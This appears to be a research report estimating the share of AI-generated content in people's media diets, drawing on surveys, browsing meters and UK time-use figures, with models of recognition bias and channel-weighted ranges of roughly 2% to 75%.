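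Fake news made up 5.0% of all the political links that reached the panel. After excluding the most extreme accounts, Grinberg and colleagues found that it made up only 1.18% of the political links in the average member's feed. They suspected that many of the extreme accounts were partly automated, so the 1.18% figure probably describes human readers better. The 1% of members with the most political links in their feeds received 12% of all such links and 74% of the fake ones. That works out to about 31% fake news among the political links that reached this group, and 1.5% among those that reached everyone else.

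Allen, Howland and colleagues used a wider denominator in 2020, combining nationally representative data on mobile, desktop and television use. They found that news of any kind made up at most 14.2% of Americans' daily media consumption, and fake news made up 0.15%. People took in about five times as much news from television as online.

This kind of concentration makes a small panel unreliable. If exposure to AI content followed the same pattern, a panel of 900 would contain about nine people with extreme exposure, but could easily contain four or 15 by chance. The pooled estimate would be 3.2% with four and 6.9% with 15.

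### Whether AI content follows the same pattern

Visokay and colleagues found AI text most often on the least-connected websites, so people browsing the web probably see less of it than its supply suggests. Fake news also reached people less than its supply suggested.

The method that Grinberg and colleagues used does not work for AI text because it judged publishers instead of articles. AI text appears in the same publications as human writing, often under the same names. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* classified 5.2% of recent articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. AI use was concentrated in some of the smaller newspapers, while many others had little or none. Tracking visits to the newspapers that use AI heavily would capture some of this text, but it would also count their human-written articles and miss AI text everywhere else. Many of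 the AI-generated articles also appeared in print, where browsing meters cannot record people reading them.

People also come across AI content without looking for it. In Pew's panel, more than half received an AI search summary within a month just by using Google. Fake news, by comparison, mostly reached people who followed a particular group of political accounts, and 27% of Americans visited a fake news site in the final weeks before the 2016 election, according to earlier research that Grinberg and colleagues cite.

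Exposure in feeds does not look small either. The 13.8% of posts in Pangram's data is more than ten times the 1.18% for fake news, although Pangram's figure covers only posts of at least 50 words and the fake news figure covers only political links.

If AI content made up 13.8% of everything people watch and read on screens, exposure to it could not be as concentrated as exposure to fake news was. If 1% of people accounted for 80% of it, they would spend at least 11% of the whole population's screen time on AI content, or 11 times the average person's total. At an average of four hours a day, that would be 44 hours a day each. So either AI's share of screen time is much smaller than its share of posts in Pangram's data, or exposure is spread over far more people than exposure to fake news was. If it is spread that widely, a panel of about a thousand people could measure it well.

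## What people report, and how exposure differs between groups

Asking people how much AI content they see costs far less than recording their screens, and a pollster can run a national survey in a few days. But someone who saw an AI-generated video last week will report it correctly only if they recognised it as AI-generated, remembered it and understood the question. Some people will also say yes because they wrongly suspected that a real video was AI-generated.

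Suppose a person sees *n* AI items and recognises each with probability *d*, and sees *m* human-made items and wrongly suspects each with probability *f*. The probability that they suspect at least one item is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ × (1 − f)ᵐ

The TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study saw an average of 332 videos a day. If none of these were AI-generated and a viewer wrongly suspected one real video in 100, the chance of suspecting at least one in a day would be 96%. If 66 of them (20%) were AI-generated, and the viewer recognised one in 20 of those and never suspected a real one, the chance would be 97%. Viewers of these two feeds would therefore give almost the same answers to a survey asking whether they had seen any AI-generated videos that day.

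### What the 2026 surveys asked

Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* reports a UK poll commissioned by Tools for Humanity, which is building a way for people to prove online that they are human and so benefits if the public worries about AI content. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) reports the survey company's own poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger US survey by Pew. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford.

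| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 2,004 UK adults who use the internet, January 2026 | Tools for Humanity | Whether they come across AI content every time they go online | 47% do |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, May 2026 | Verasight | "How often do you see AI on social media?" | 80% at least sometimes, 20% always |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Pew | "Just your impression", how often they interact with AI | 36% at least several times a day |
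| Simon | Adults in nine countries, 2026 | Reuters Institute | Whether they saw a label in the last week saying content was made with AI | 24% on average |

None of these percentages measures how much of the content people see is AI-generated. Public First's 47% could include both someone who sees one AI post every time they go online and someone whose feed is mostly AI-generated.

Other answers in the same poll are hard to reconcile with the 47%. According to the report, 55% of UK adults had seen an image, video or audio clip in the last year that they suspected was AI-generated or fake. But Public First's summary of the poll, *Is the internet starting to feel less human?*, describes the 55% as people who had encountered bots, synthetic media or deepfakes. Of those who had encountered AI, 42% had encountered synthetic media. If the summary's description is right, only about 23% of adults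 said they had encountered synthetic media in the last year. Yet 68% said they had at some point mistaken AI content for real and later found out, and 73% of those, or about half of all adults, said this had happened in the last month. Respondents probably understood "AI-generated content" more broadly than "synthetic media", a term few people use.

People also count much more than generated content as AI. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 28% of US adults told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day. They must have been thinking mostly of older technology, such as voice assistants. The figure fell to 22% in February 2024 and reached 36% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages rose from a few per cent to about a quarter, so the survey answers are a poor guide to how fast AI content is spreading.

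By contrast, the 24% who saw a label are probably a small part of those who saw AI content, because platforms leave many AI posts unlabelled and newspapers seldom disclose AI use. Simon also reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point news summary written by AI. People could report this only if they recognised the summary as AI-written or saw a label.

Surveys of AI search summaries should be more reliable, because Google labels the summaries. Even so, three figures for UK adults from about the same time range from 53% to 75%. The marketing agency Mediaworks (2025), summarising research by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 53% see AI summaries frequently. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 64% had seen an AI answer to a search in the last week. Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, reports that 75% encounter them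 at all. This order makes sense, because more people should say yes when a question asks about less frequent exposure.

The 2025 Reuters Institute survey also allows a rough check for false reports. In France, 29% said they had seen an AI search answer in the last week, although Google had not yet launched its AI summaries there. Some may have used another search engine or counted a chatbot's reply, while others may have mistaken an ordinary extract for an AI summary. The largest correction the French figure could justify, using the Rogan–Gladen formula, would lower the UK's 64% to (0.64 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or 49%. This assumes that every French report was mistaken and that people in the UK made the same mistake equally often.

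### Playlists and browsing records

The best-known comparison of people's beliefs with records comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2026. Wendel reports that 74% of the survey's 6,672 music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but that "57% of people actually do" have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% of them (74 + 57 − 100) would have AI music in their playlists while believing they had none.

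The 74% covers users of any streaming service who answered the survey, while the 57% covers only people who joined Deezer from other services that October. People who switch services may have larger or more varied collections than most, which would make them more likely to have at least one AI-generated track. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the gap, because it sells itself as the service that detects and tags AI music.

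Many listeners cannot tell whether they have heard AI music. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% could not tell them apart, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In a survey reported in Deezer (2025), 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% were unsure. Deezer's own users may often be right to believe this, since the service keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations.

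Search and chatbot use allow rougher comparisons. In the browsing records for March 2025, 58% of US adults made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 61% of Americans said they had seen an AI search answer in the past week. In February 2026, 60% told Pew that they read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. The browsing records miss searches in phone apps and on other search engines, so higher survey figures don't necessarily mean that people overstated their exposure.

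Logged chatbot use is lower than self-reported use. Pew Research Center found that 13% of its panel opened the website of an AI tool such as a chatbot in March 2025, whereas a third of US adults said in August 2024 that they had ever used a chatbot. Most of that difference could come from people who use the phone app or tried a chatbot once. A cleaner test would be to ask members of a metered panel what they had seen in the past week and check each answer against that person's log.

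### Three kinds of evidence about groups

Claims that one group sees more AI content than another can be based on what people say they saw, on records of what they did, or on how much AI content exists in their country or language. The table gives an example of each where figures exist.

| | Reported encounters | Recorded behaviour | AI share of available content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Public First: 71% of UK adults aged 18–24 and 33% of those 65 and over met bots, synthetic media or deepfakes in the last year | Pew Research Center: 20% of US adults under 30 and 13% of all adults visited a chatbot site in a month | No figures |
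| Education | No figures | Pew Research Center: no major difference in visits to pages that mention AI | No figures |
| Country | Reuters Institute: 70% in Argentina and 29% in France saw an AI search answer in the last week | No comparable figures | Stanusch and colleagues: AI imagery in about 37% of TikTok results for the pope in Poland and 5–6% in Spain |
| Language | No figures | No figures | Visokay and colleagues: 32.8% of English-only web pages and 17.0% of pages with no English |

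The blanks matter because one column can't substitute for another. Someone who reads only Finnish may still read chatbot answers all day, and someone with plenty of English AI text available may spend the day watching films.

### Age and the people AI has never fooled

In the UK poll, 61% of people aged 65 and over said AI-generated content had never fooled them, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 24. This gap doesn't establish that older people are harder to fool, because the question covered only content that people first believed and later discovered was AI-generated. Someone who believed a fake and never found out would honestly answer "never".

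A simple model separates the possible causes. Suppose discoveries of this kind happen at random, at the same average rate for everyone in an age group. The share of people with no discoveries is then e⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the average number per person. A share of 11% gives *k* = 2.2 and a share of 61% gives *k* = 0.49, so older people made about 22% as many discoveries as younger ones. The average number is a product of three things:

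k = AI items seen × share believed × share of those later found out

Each row below would produce the poll's result. The numbers give older people's value as a multiple of younger people's.

| Explanation | AI items seen | Share believed | Share later found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people see much less AI content | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| They spot it much better | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| They seldom find out afterwards | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
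| They see half as much, believe it twice as often and seldom find out | 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 |

Public First suggests that older people may spend less time online and use services where AI content is less visible, but also that they may be less aware of it. Its older respondents were less confident about identifying AI content, which is evidence against the idea that they spot it much better. The poll can't distinguish between the other explanations, so it can't show how much less AI content older people see, if they see less at all.

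The same confusion can occur within one person. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a study based on long interviews with 17 children, quotes a 17-year-old who said she probably did not get much AI content in her main TikTok feed. But she also said she was bad at recognising it, and sometimes learned from the comments that a post she had thought real was AI-generated. According to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 52% of teenagers were confident that they could recognise AI content, but a quarter of those failed to identify the AI-generated image they were shown.

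The evidence on chatbots is firmer because people know when they use one. In the US survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), based on 7,533 UK adults, found that 54% used AI tools, rising to 79% among those aged 16 to 24. The US browsing records show a similar age pattern. Younger adults almost certainly read more chatbot answers on average, but only self-reports suggest that their feeds contain more AI content.

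### Education, income and sex

The education finding from the browsing records covers pages that mention AI, whether or not AI wrote them, so it is weak evidence of who reads more AI text. Income is a partial proxy for education, and in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Men and women were about equally likely to use them, but 27% of men and 20% of women did so daily. These figures cover only chatbots. UK women spend 26 minutes a day longer online than men, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). If the pattern is similar elsewhere, women could see more AI items in feeds while men read more chatbot answers.

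### Country and language

Differences between countries reflect which products companies have launched as well as what people do. France's 29% would presumably have been higher if Google's summaries had been available there. Wendel reports that 63% of Brazilians believed they had listened to fully AI-generated music, up from 46% in 2025, while 46% of people in Japan said they never had, compared with 32% across all eight countries. Brazilians may hear more AI music, or may be more likely to suspect that music is AI-generated. The 17-point rise in Brazil could come from AI music itself, from news coverage of it, or from both.

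*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) separates deliberate use of AI from incidental exposure, which happens when people encounter AI in a service they use for something else. About half of people in the nine countries it covers now use generative AI each week. Two countries with equal chatbot use could still differ widely in incidental exposure if only one has AI search summaries. Press Gazette reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% globally but did not rise in the UK and US. Those two countries supply most of the data, so their trends can mislead about global use.

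The languages a survey uses limit what it can show about language groups. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, and its estimates for Asian Americans cover only English speakers. It found that 70% of this group use chatbots, compared with 46% to 49% of White, Black and Hispanic adults, but the high rate may not hold for Asian Americans who read mainly in another language. Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English, so a lower measured AI share on non-English web pages doesn't prove that their readers see less AI text.

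### What an average hides

Suppose 100 people each watch 332 videos a day. For 90 of them, 4% of the videos are AI-generated, and for the other ten, 64% are. The average share is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 10%, although nobody's own share is 10%. The 90 each see about 13 AI videos a day, while the other ten each see more than 200. All 100 could truthfully tell a pollster that they come across AI content every time they go online, so their answers might not distinguish the two groups.

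Group averages also hide this minority. If the ten heavily exposed people all belonged to a group of 20 young adults, that group would average 34% and everyone else 4%. Young adults would then see more than eight times as much AI content on average, although half of them would see no more than people outside the group.

Pew's browsing records show a similar skew for a related measure, visits to pages that mention AI. These made up 7% of all visits, which works out to an average of roughly 205 per person among those who made any, while the median was 60. A useful study of exposure to AI content would therefore report the average, the median and the share of people whose exposure exceeds some high level, such as half of their viewing time.

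### The people no study covers

No study has measured the AI share of what children see. Ofcom reports that 56% of UK children aged 8 to 17 use AI, and all 17 children in *Children's Media Lives* said they had come across AI-generated content. But the children chose which clips of their screens to record, and Ofcom notes that they may have seen AI content without recognising it.

The monitoring software in Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) recorded the websites and apps that children aged 8 to 14 used over 28 days. It could show how long a child spent on YouTube, but not how many of the videos were AI-generated. The youngest children can't answer survey questions about AI, yet 65% of parents of children aged six months to two years say their child goes online, according to Ofcom. Children's exposure could be high, since Kapwing's staff judged more than half of the videos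 they checked in TikTok's kids category to be AI slop.

The other large gap in survey coverage is poorer countries. The Reuters Institute surveyed Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US, and the Deezer–Ipsos survey covered Brazil and seven rich countries. Neither included a country in Africa or South Asia. Kapwing found more AI slop among the top trending YouTube channels in Pakistan and Egypt than in the US, so there is no reason to assume that AI content mainly reaches people in the surveyed countries.

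## Combining the channels into one estimate

The figures for web pages, feeds, music and chatbots each describe one part of a person's day. To combine them, a researcher can weight the AI share of each channel by the time people spend on it:

intake share = Σ(t_c × a_c) / Σ t_c

Here *t_c* is the time spent on channel *c*, *a_c* is the AI-generated share of that time, and Σ means the sum over all channels. If a person spends 60 minutes on a feed that is 20% AI and 180 minutes watching television that is 2% AI, the intake share is (12 + 3.6) / 240, or 6.5%.

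The formula is valid only if the channels do not overlap, but the channels in published time figures often do. Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026) gives 51 minutes a day for video-sharing platforms, which include YouTube and TikTok. Adding that to a separate figure for time in the TikTok app would count some minutes twice.

People also use two media at once, so the estimate depends on how overlapping time is counted. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), Ampere Analysis found that British and American adults spend 11 hours a day with media, including such overlaps. Suppose someone scrolls a feed that is 20% AI for 40 minutes while watching a programme with no AI content. The AI share is 10% if both media count in full, and 20% if all their attention was on the feed.

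Each *a_c* must also describe what people see rather than what exists. About a third of English-only web pages contain AI text, according to Visokay and colleagues, but Graphite's search data suggest that an AI article appears in Google results about a third as often as a human-written one. If people also spend the same time reading each kind of article, the AI share of web reading is (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3), or about 14%.

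Finally, every channel should use the same definition of AI-generated, but the available sources define it differently. Deezer counts only songs that AI made entirely, while the study of American newspapers also counts articles that AI partly wrote. The calculation below mixes the two definitions, so it only illustrates the method.

### Minutes per day in the UK

The UK suits this exercise because it has recent figures for most channels, largely from meters rather than surveys. For television, Ofcom reports average daily viewing per person aged four and over in 2025: 90 minutes of live broadcasts, 21 of recordings, 28 of broadcasters' on-demand services and 42 of streaming services such as Netflix, for a total of 181 minutes. The average person watches about 91 hours of broadcasters' news a year, or 15 minutes a day, which leaves 166 minutes for everything else.

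*Online Market Overview* (2026), from UKOM, the body that endorses the UK's online audience measurements, gives total minutes spent in the most-used phone and tablet apps in March 2026. Dividing by 52.6 million internet users and 31 days gives 36 minutes a day on Facebook, 21 on Instagram and 20 on TikTok. Ofcom's 2025 figures for X, Reddit and LinkedIn add about 6, bringing the total for social feeds to 82. YouTube's app accounts for 34 minutes, and Ofcom's figure of 19 minutes for YouTube on television sets brings the YouTube total to 53. WhatsApp and Snapchat together account for 22 minutes.

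Other measurements of social media use are higher. The survey in The Media Leader's *IPA TouchPoints* found 94 minutes a day among UK adults, and Ampere found 106 minutes in its UK and US data.

People listen to 1.007 billion hours of radio a week, or 149 minutes a day for each person aged 15 and over. In a separate survey that Ofcom cites, live radio makes up 52% of audio time and streamed music 23%. Scaling from the radio figure gives 66 minutes a day of streamed music and about 60 of podcasts, audiobooks and other listening. These figures leave out music videos, since YouTube's minutes already include many of them. UKOM's figure for Spotify is only 4 minutes because it does not count an app playing in the background.

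Reading is harder to measure. Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025) found that visitors to online news services spent 10 minutes a day on them, and 97% of online adults visited one. No equivalent figure exists for other web pages. In the same data, 77 minutes a day went to organisations that average less than two minutes each, but those include shops, games and banks as well as sites people read. The calculation assumes 30 minutes a day.

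The only published daily figure for chatbots is a US forecast. It comes from the market research company EMARKETER's *Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026* (2026) and is averaged over all US adults. The figure could also fit the UK, judging by the share of adults who use chatbots. That share is two-thirds in the UK, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and was about half in the US in February 2026.

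UK meter data point to far less than 16 minutes a day. In May 2025, online adults spent an average of less than two minutes a day on OpenAI's services. Chatbot use has grown since then, but the number of users has not risen nearly eightfold. IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), a page that the online advertising trade group keeps updating, shows the monthly audience for AI tools rising from 20.2 million in July 2025 to 26.4 million in April 2026. The meters miss most work computers, and IAB UK's category leaves out the Gemini and Copilot iPhone apps, so the true figure could be well above two minutes. The calculation uses 16 minutes and then tests how much that choice affects the result.

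These minutes add up to 669, or just over 11 hours, close to Ampere's total. The match is partly coincidence, since Ampere also counts video games. The figures also describe slightly different populations. UKOM covers only the 91% of people aged 15 and over who use the internet, so its minutes would be about a tenth lower if averaged over everyone in that age group.

### A low and a high AI share for each channel

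| Channel | Minutes a day | Low AI share | High AI share | AI minutes | Basis for AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television and streaming, except news | 166 | 0% | 100% | 0–166 | Unknown |
| Radio | 149 | 0% | 100% | 0–149 | Unknown |
| Social feeds | 82 | 3% | 59% | 2.5–48.4 | Inferred |
| Streamed music | 66 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1–0.7 | Measured |
| Podcasts and other audio | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0–60 | Unknown |
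| YouTube | 53 | 0% | 21% | 0–11.1 | Inferred |
| Web pages, except news | 30 | 3% | 33% | 0.9–9.9 | Inferred |
| Messaging | 22 | 0% | 100% | 0–22 | Unknown |
| Chatbots | 16 | 50% | 100% | 8–16 | Inferred |
| Television news | 15 | 0% | 100% | 0–15 | Unknown |
| Online news | 10 | 0% | 9% | 0–0.9 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **669** | **1.7%** | **75%** | **11.5–499** | |

Only the music figure comes from a measurement of what people play, and it describes Deezer's listeners rather than the UK's. For social feeds, the low figure is the AI share Stanusch and colleagues found in Instagram search results, and the high figure is Kapwing's result for a new TikTok account. The real share could fall outside this range, and nobody has measured Facebook, where people spend the most time. YouTube's high figure of 21% comes from Kapwing's test of short videos, so it is weak evidence about all viewing.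 The low figure is zero because no study has checked the longer videos that people watch on television sets.

The 3% for web pages is the corrected AI share of the articles that Google ranked first in 2025, and the 33% is the AI share of all English-only pages supplied. For online news, 9% is the share of American newspaper articles that AI wholly or partly wrote. For chatbots, the low value of 50% is a guess at the share of time that users spend reading instead of typing requests and waiting.

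No study gives an AI share for television, radio, podcasts or private messages. The only way to avoid making assumptions about these channels is to let each share range from 0% to 100%, which gives a combined estimate between 2% and 75%. That range is so wide that it includes almost every plausible estimate.

Narrowing the range requires a judgement about the unmeasured channels. If AI made at most 10% of what people watch, hear and read on them, the upper end falls from 75% to 19%. No data support the 10% figure. Live sport, familiar radio presenters and messages from friends make a much higher figure hard to believe, but AI-drafted scripts could already be common. Each 10 percentage points added to the assumed maximum for television programmes raises the upper end by 2.5 points, so readers can substitute their own guess.

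Each end of the range assumes that every channel is at its extreme at once. That is unlikely, so the true figure probably lies some way inside the range.

### Which channels make the range so wide

A channel's contribution to the width is its minutes multiplied by the gap between its high and low shares, divided by total minutes. The table gives the contributions in percentage points.

| Channel | Unmeasured channels at 0–100% | Unmeasured channels at 0–10% |
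|---|---|---|
| Television and streaming, except news | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Radio | 22.3 | 2.2 |
| Podcasts and other audio | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Social feeds | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Messaging | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Television news | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| YouTube | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Web pages, except news | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Chatbots | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Streamed music and online news | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total width** | **72.9** | **17.4** |

Without assumptions, television and radio account for most of the uncertainty because people spend so much time on them. The web, which researchers have studied most closely, accounts for less than two points in either column, so a perfect count of AI text on web pages would barely change the estimate for the whole day.

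Television might be fairly easy to measure because a few companies supply most of it. According to Ofcom, the BBC, ITV, Sky, Channel 4, Channel 5 and Netflix account for about three-quarters of the time people spend on broadcasters and streaming services. If those companies disclosed how they used AI in their most-watched programmes, and the AI share of programmes was at most 2%, the upper bound would fall from 75% to 50%. The companies would have to report scripts, voices and pictures separately.

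If the 10% ceiling is accepted, social feeds are the first channel to examine, because they account for about 40% of the remaining width of the range. Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance make up 76 of the 82 minutes spent on feeds, so a random sample of views from these two companies would cover nearly all of that time. If the sample put the AI share of feeds between 10% and 20%, the range for the whole day would narrow from 2–19% to 3–14%.

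Channels that people spend little time on add little to the total, even when their AI share is high. Online adults spend an average of about 2.3 minutes a day on Google Search in Ofcom's data. If AI wrote everything on the results pages, that would add about a third of a percentage point to the total, so the table omits Search.

### Changing the unit and the choice of channels

The next table repeats the calculation with different choices. Except in the first two rows, AI's share of the unmeasured channels is between 0% and 10%.

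| Version | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All channels, unmeasured ones at 0–100% | 2% | 75% |
| Only channels with some evidence | 4% | 34% |
| All channels | 2% | 19% |
| Leaving out chatbots | 0.5% | 17% |
| Leaving out all audio | 3% | 27% |
| Words, with 260 words a day of AI answers | 1% | 18% |
| Words, with 16 minutes a day of reading chatbot answers | 7% | 23% |

The second row covers 257 of the 669 minutes. It is the easiest version to defend with data, but it leaves out television and radio, so it will tend to overstate AI's share if applied to the remaining minutes.

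Leaving out chatbots cuts the low estimate by more than two-thirds, because they supply 8 of the 11.5 AI minutes in that estimate. Assuming two minutes of chatbot time instead of 16 lowers it almost as much, giving a range of 0.7% to 17%. A claim that AI makes up at least 2% of British people's intake therefore depends on an American forecast and on counting answers that people asked for.

People often have the radio on while they drive or cook, so one could count only media they watch or read. Leaving out all audio would remove 275 minutes and raise the upper end of the estimate from 19% to 27%.

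Redoing the sum in words requires a rate for each channel. The assumed rates are 240 words a minute for web pages and online news, 150 for television news, 120 for YouTube, podcasts and other audio, 100 for other television and for messages, 75 for radio (much of which is music), 60 for social feeds and zero for streamed music. The total is about 60,000 words a day, most of them spoken. Web pages make up 12% of the words but only 4% of the minutes. The AI shares are the same as before, which is crude for video because a clip with AI pictures may have a human script.

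In this version, AI answers contribute about 260 words a day, which is the estimate for American adults based on message counts and search summaries. The range hardly changes, because text counts for more than before and chatbots count for less.

But 16 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute would be 3,840 words, which is 23 times the 165 that the message counts imply for chatbots alone. People may spend much of the 16 minutes typing, waiting, or doing work such as making images. The forecast may also be too high, or the assumed answers too short. If people do read for all 16 minutes, the low end of the word-based range rises from 1% to 7%.

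### One average for very different people

The time weights also differ greatly by age. UKOM's figures imply that internet users aged 15 to 24 spend about 54 minutes a day on TikTok, while those aged 55 and over spend about 4. If 59% of TikTok viewing were AI-generated for both groups, the younger group would see 32 minutes of AI video a day there and the older group 2. The pattern is reversed for live television, which people aged 16 to 24 watch for 12 minutes a day and those aged 75 and over watch for 274. AI's share of an older person's intake therefore depends mostly on what broadcasters show, while a younger person's depends much more on what platforms recommend.
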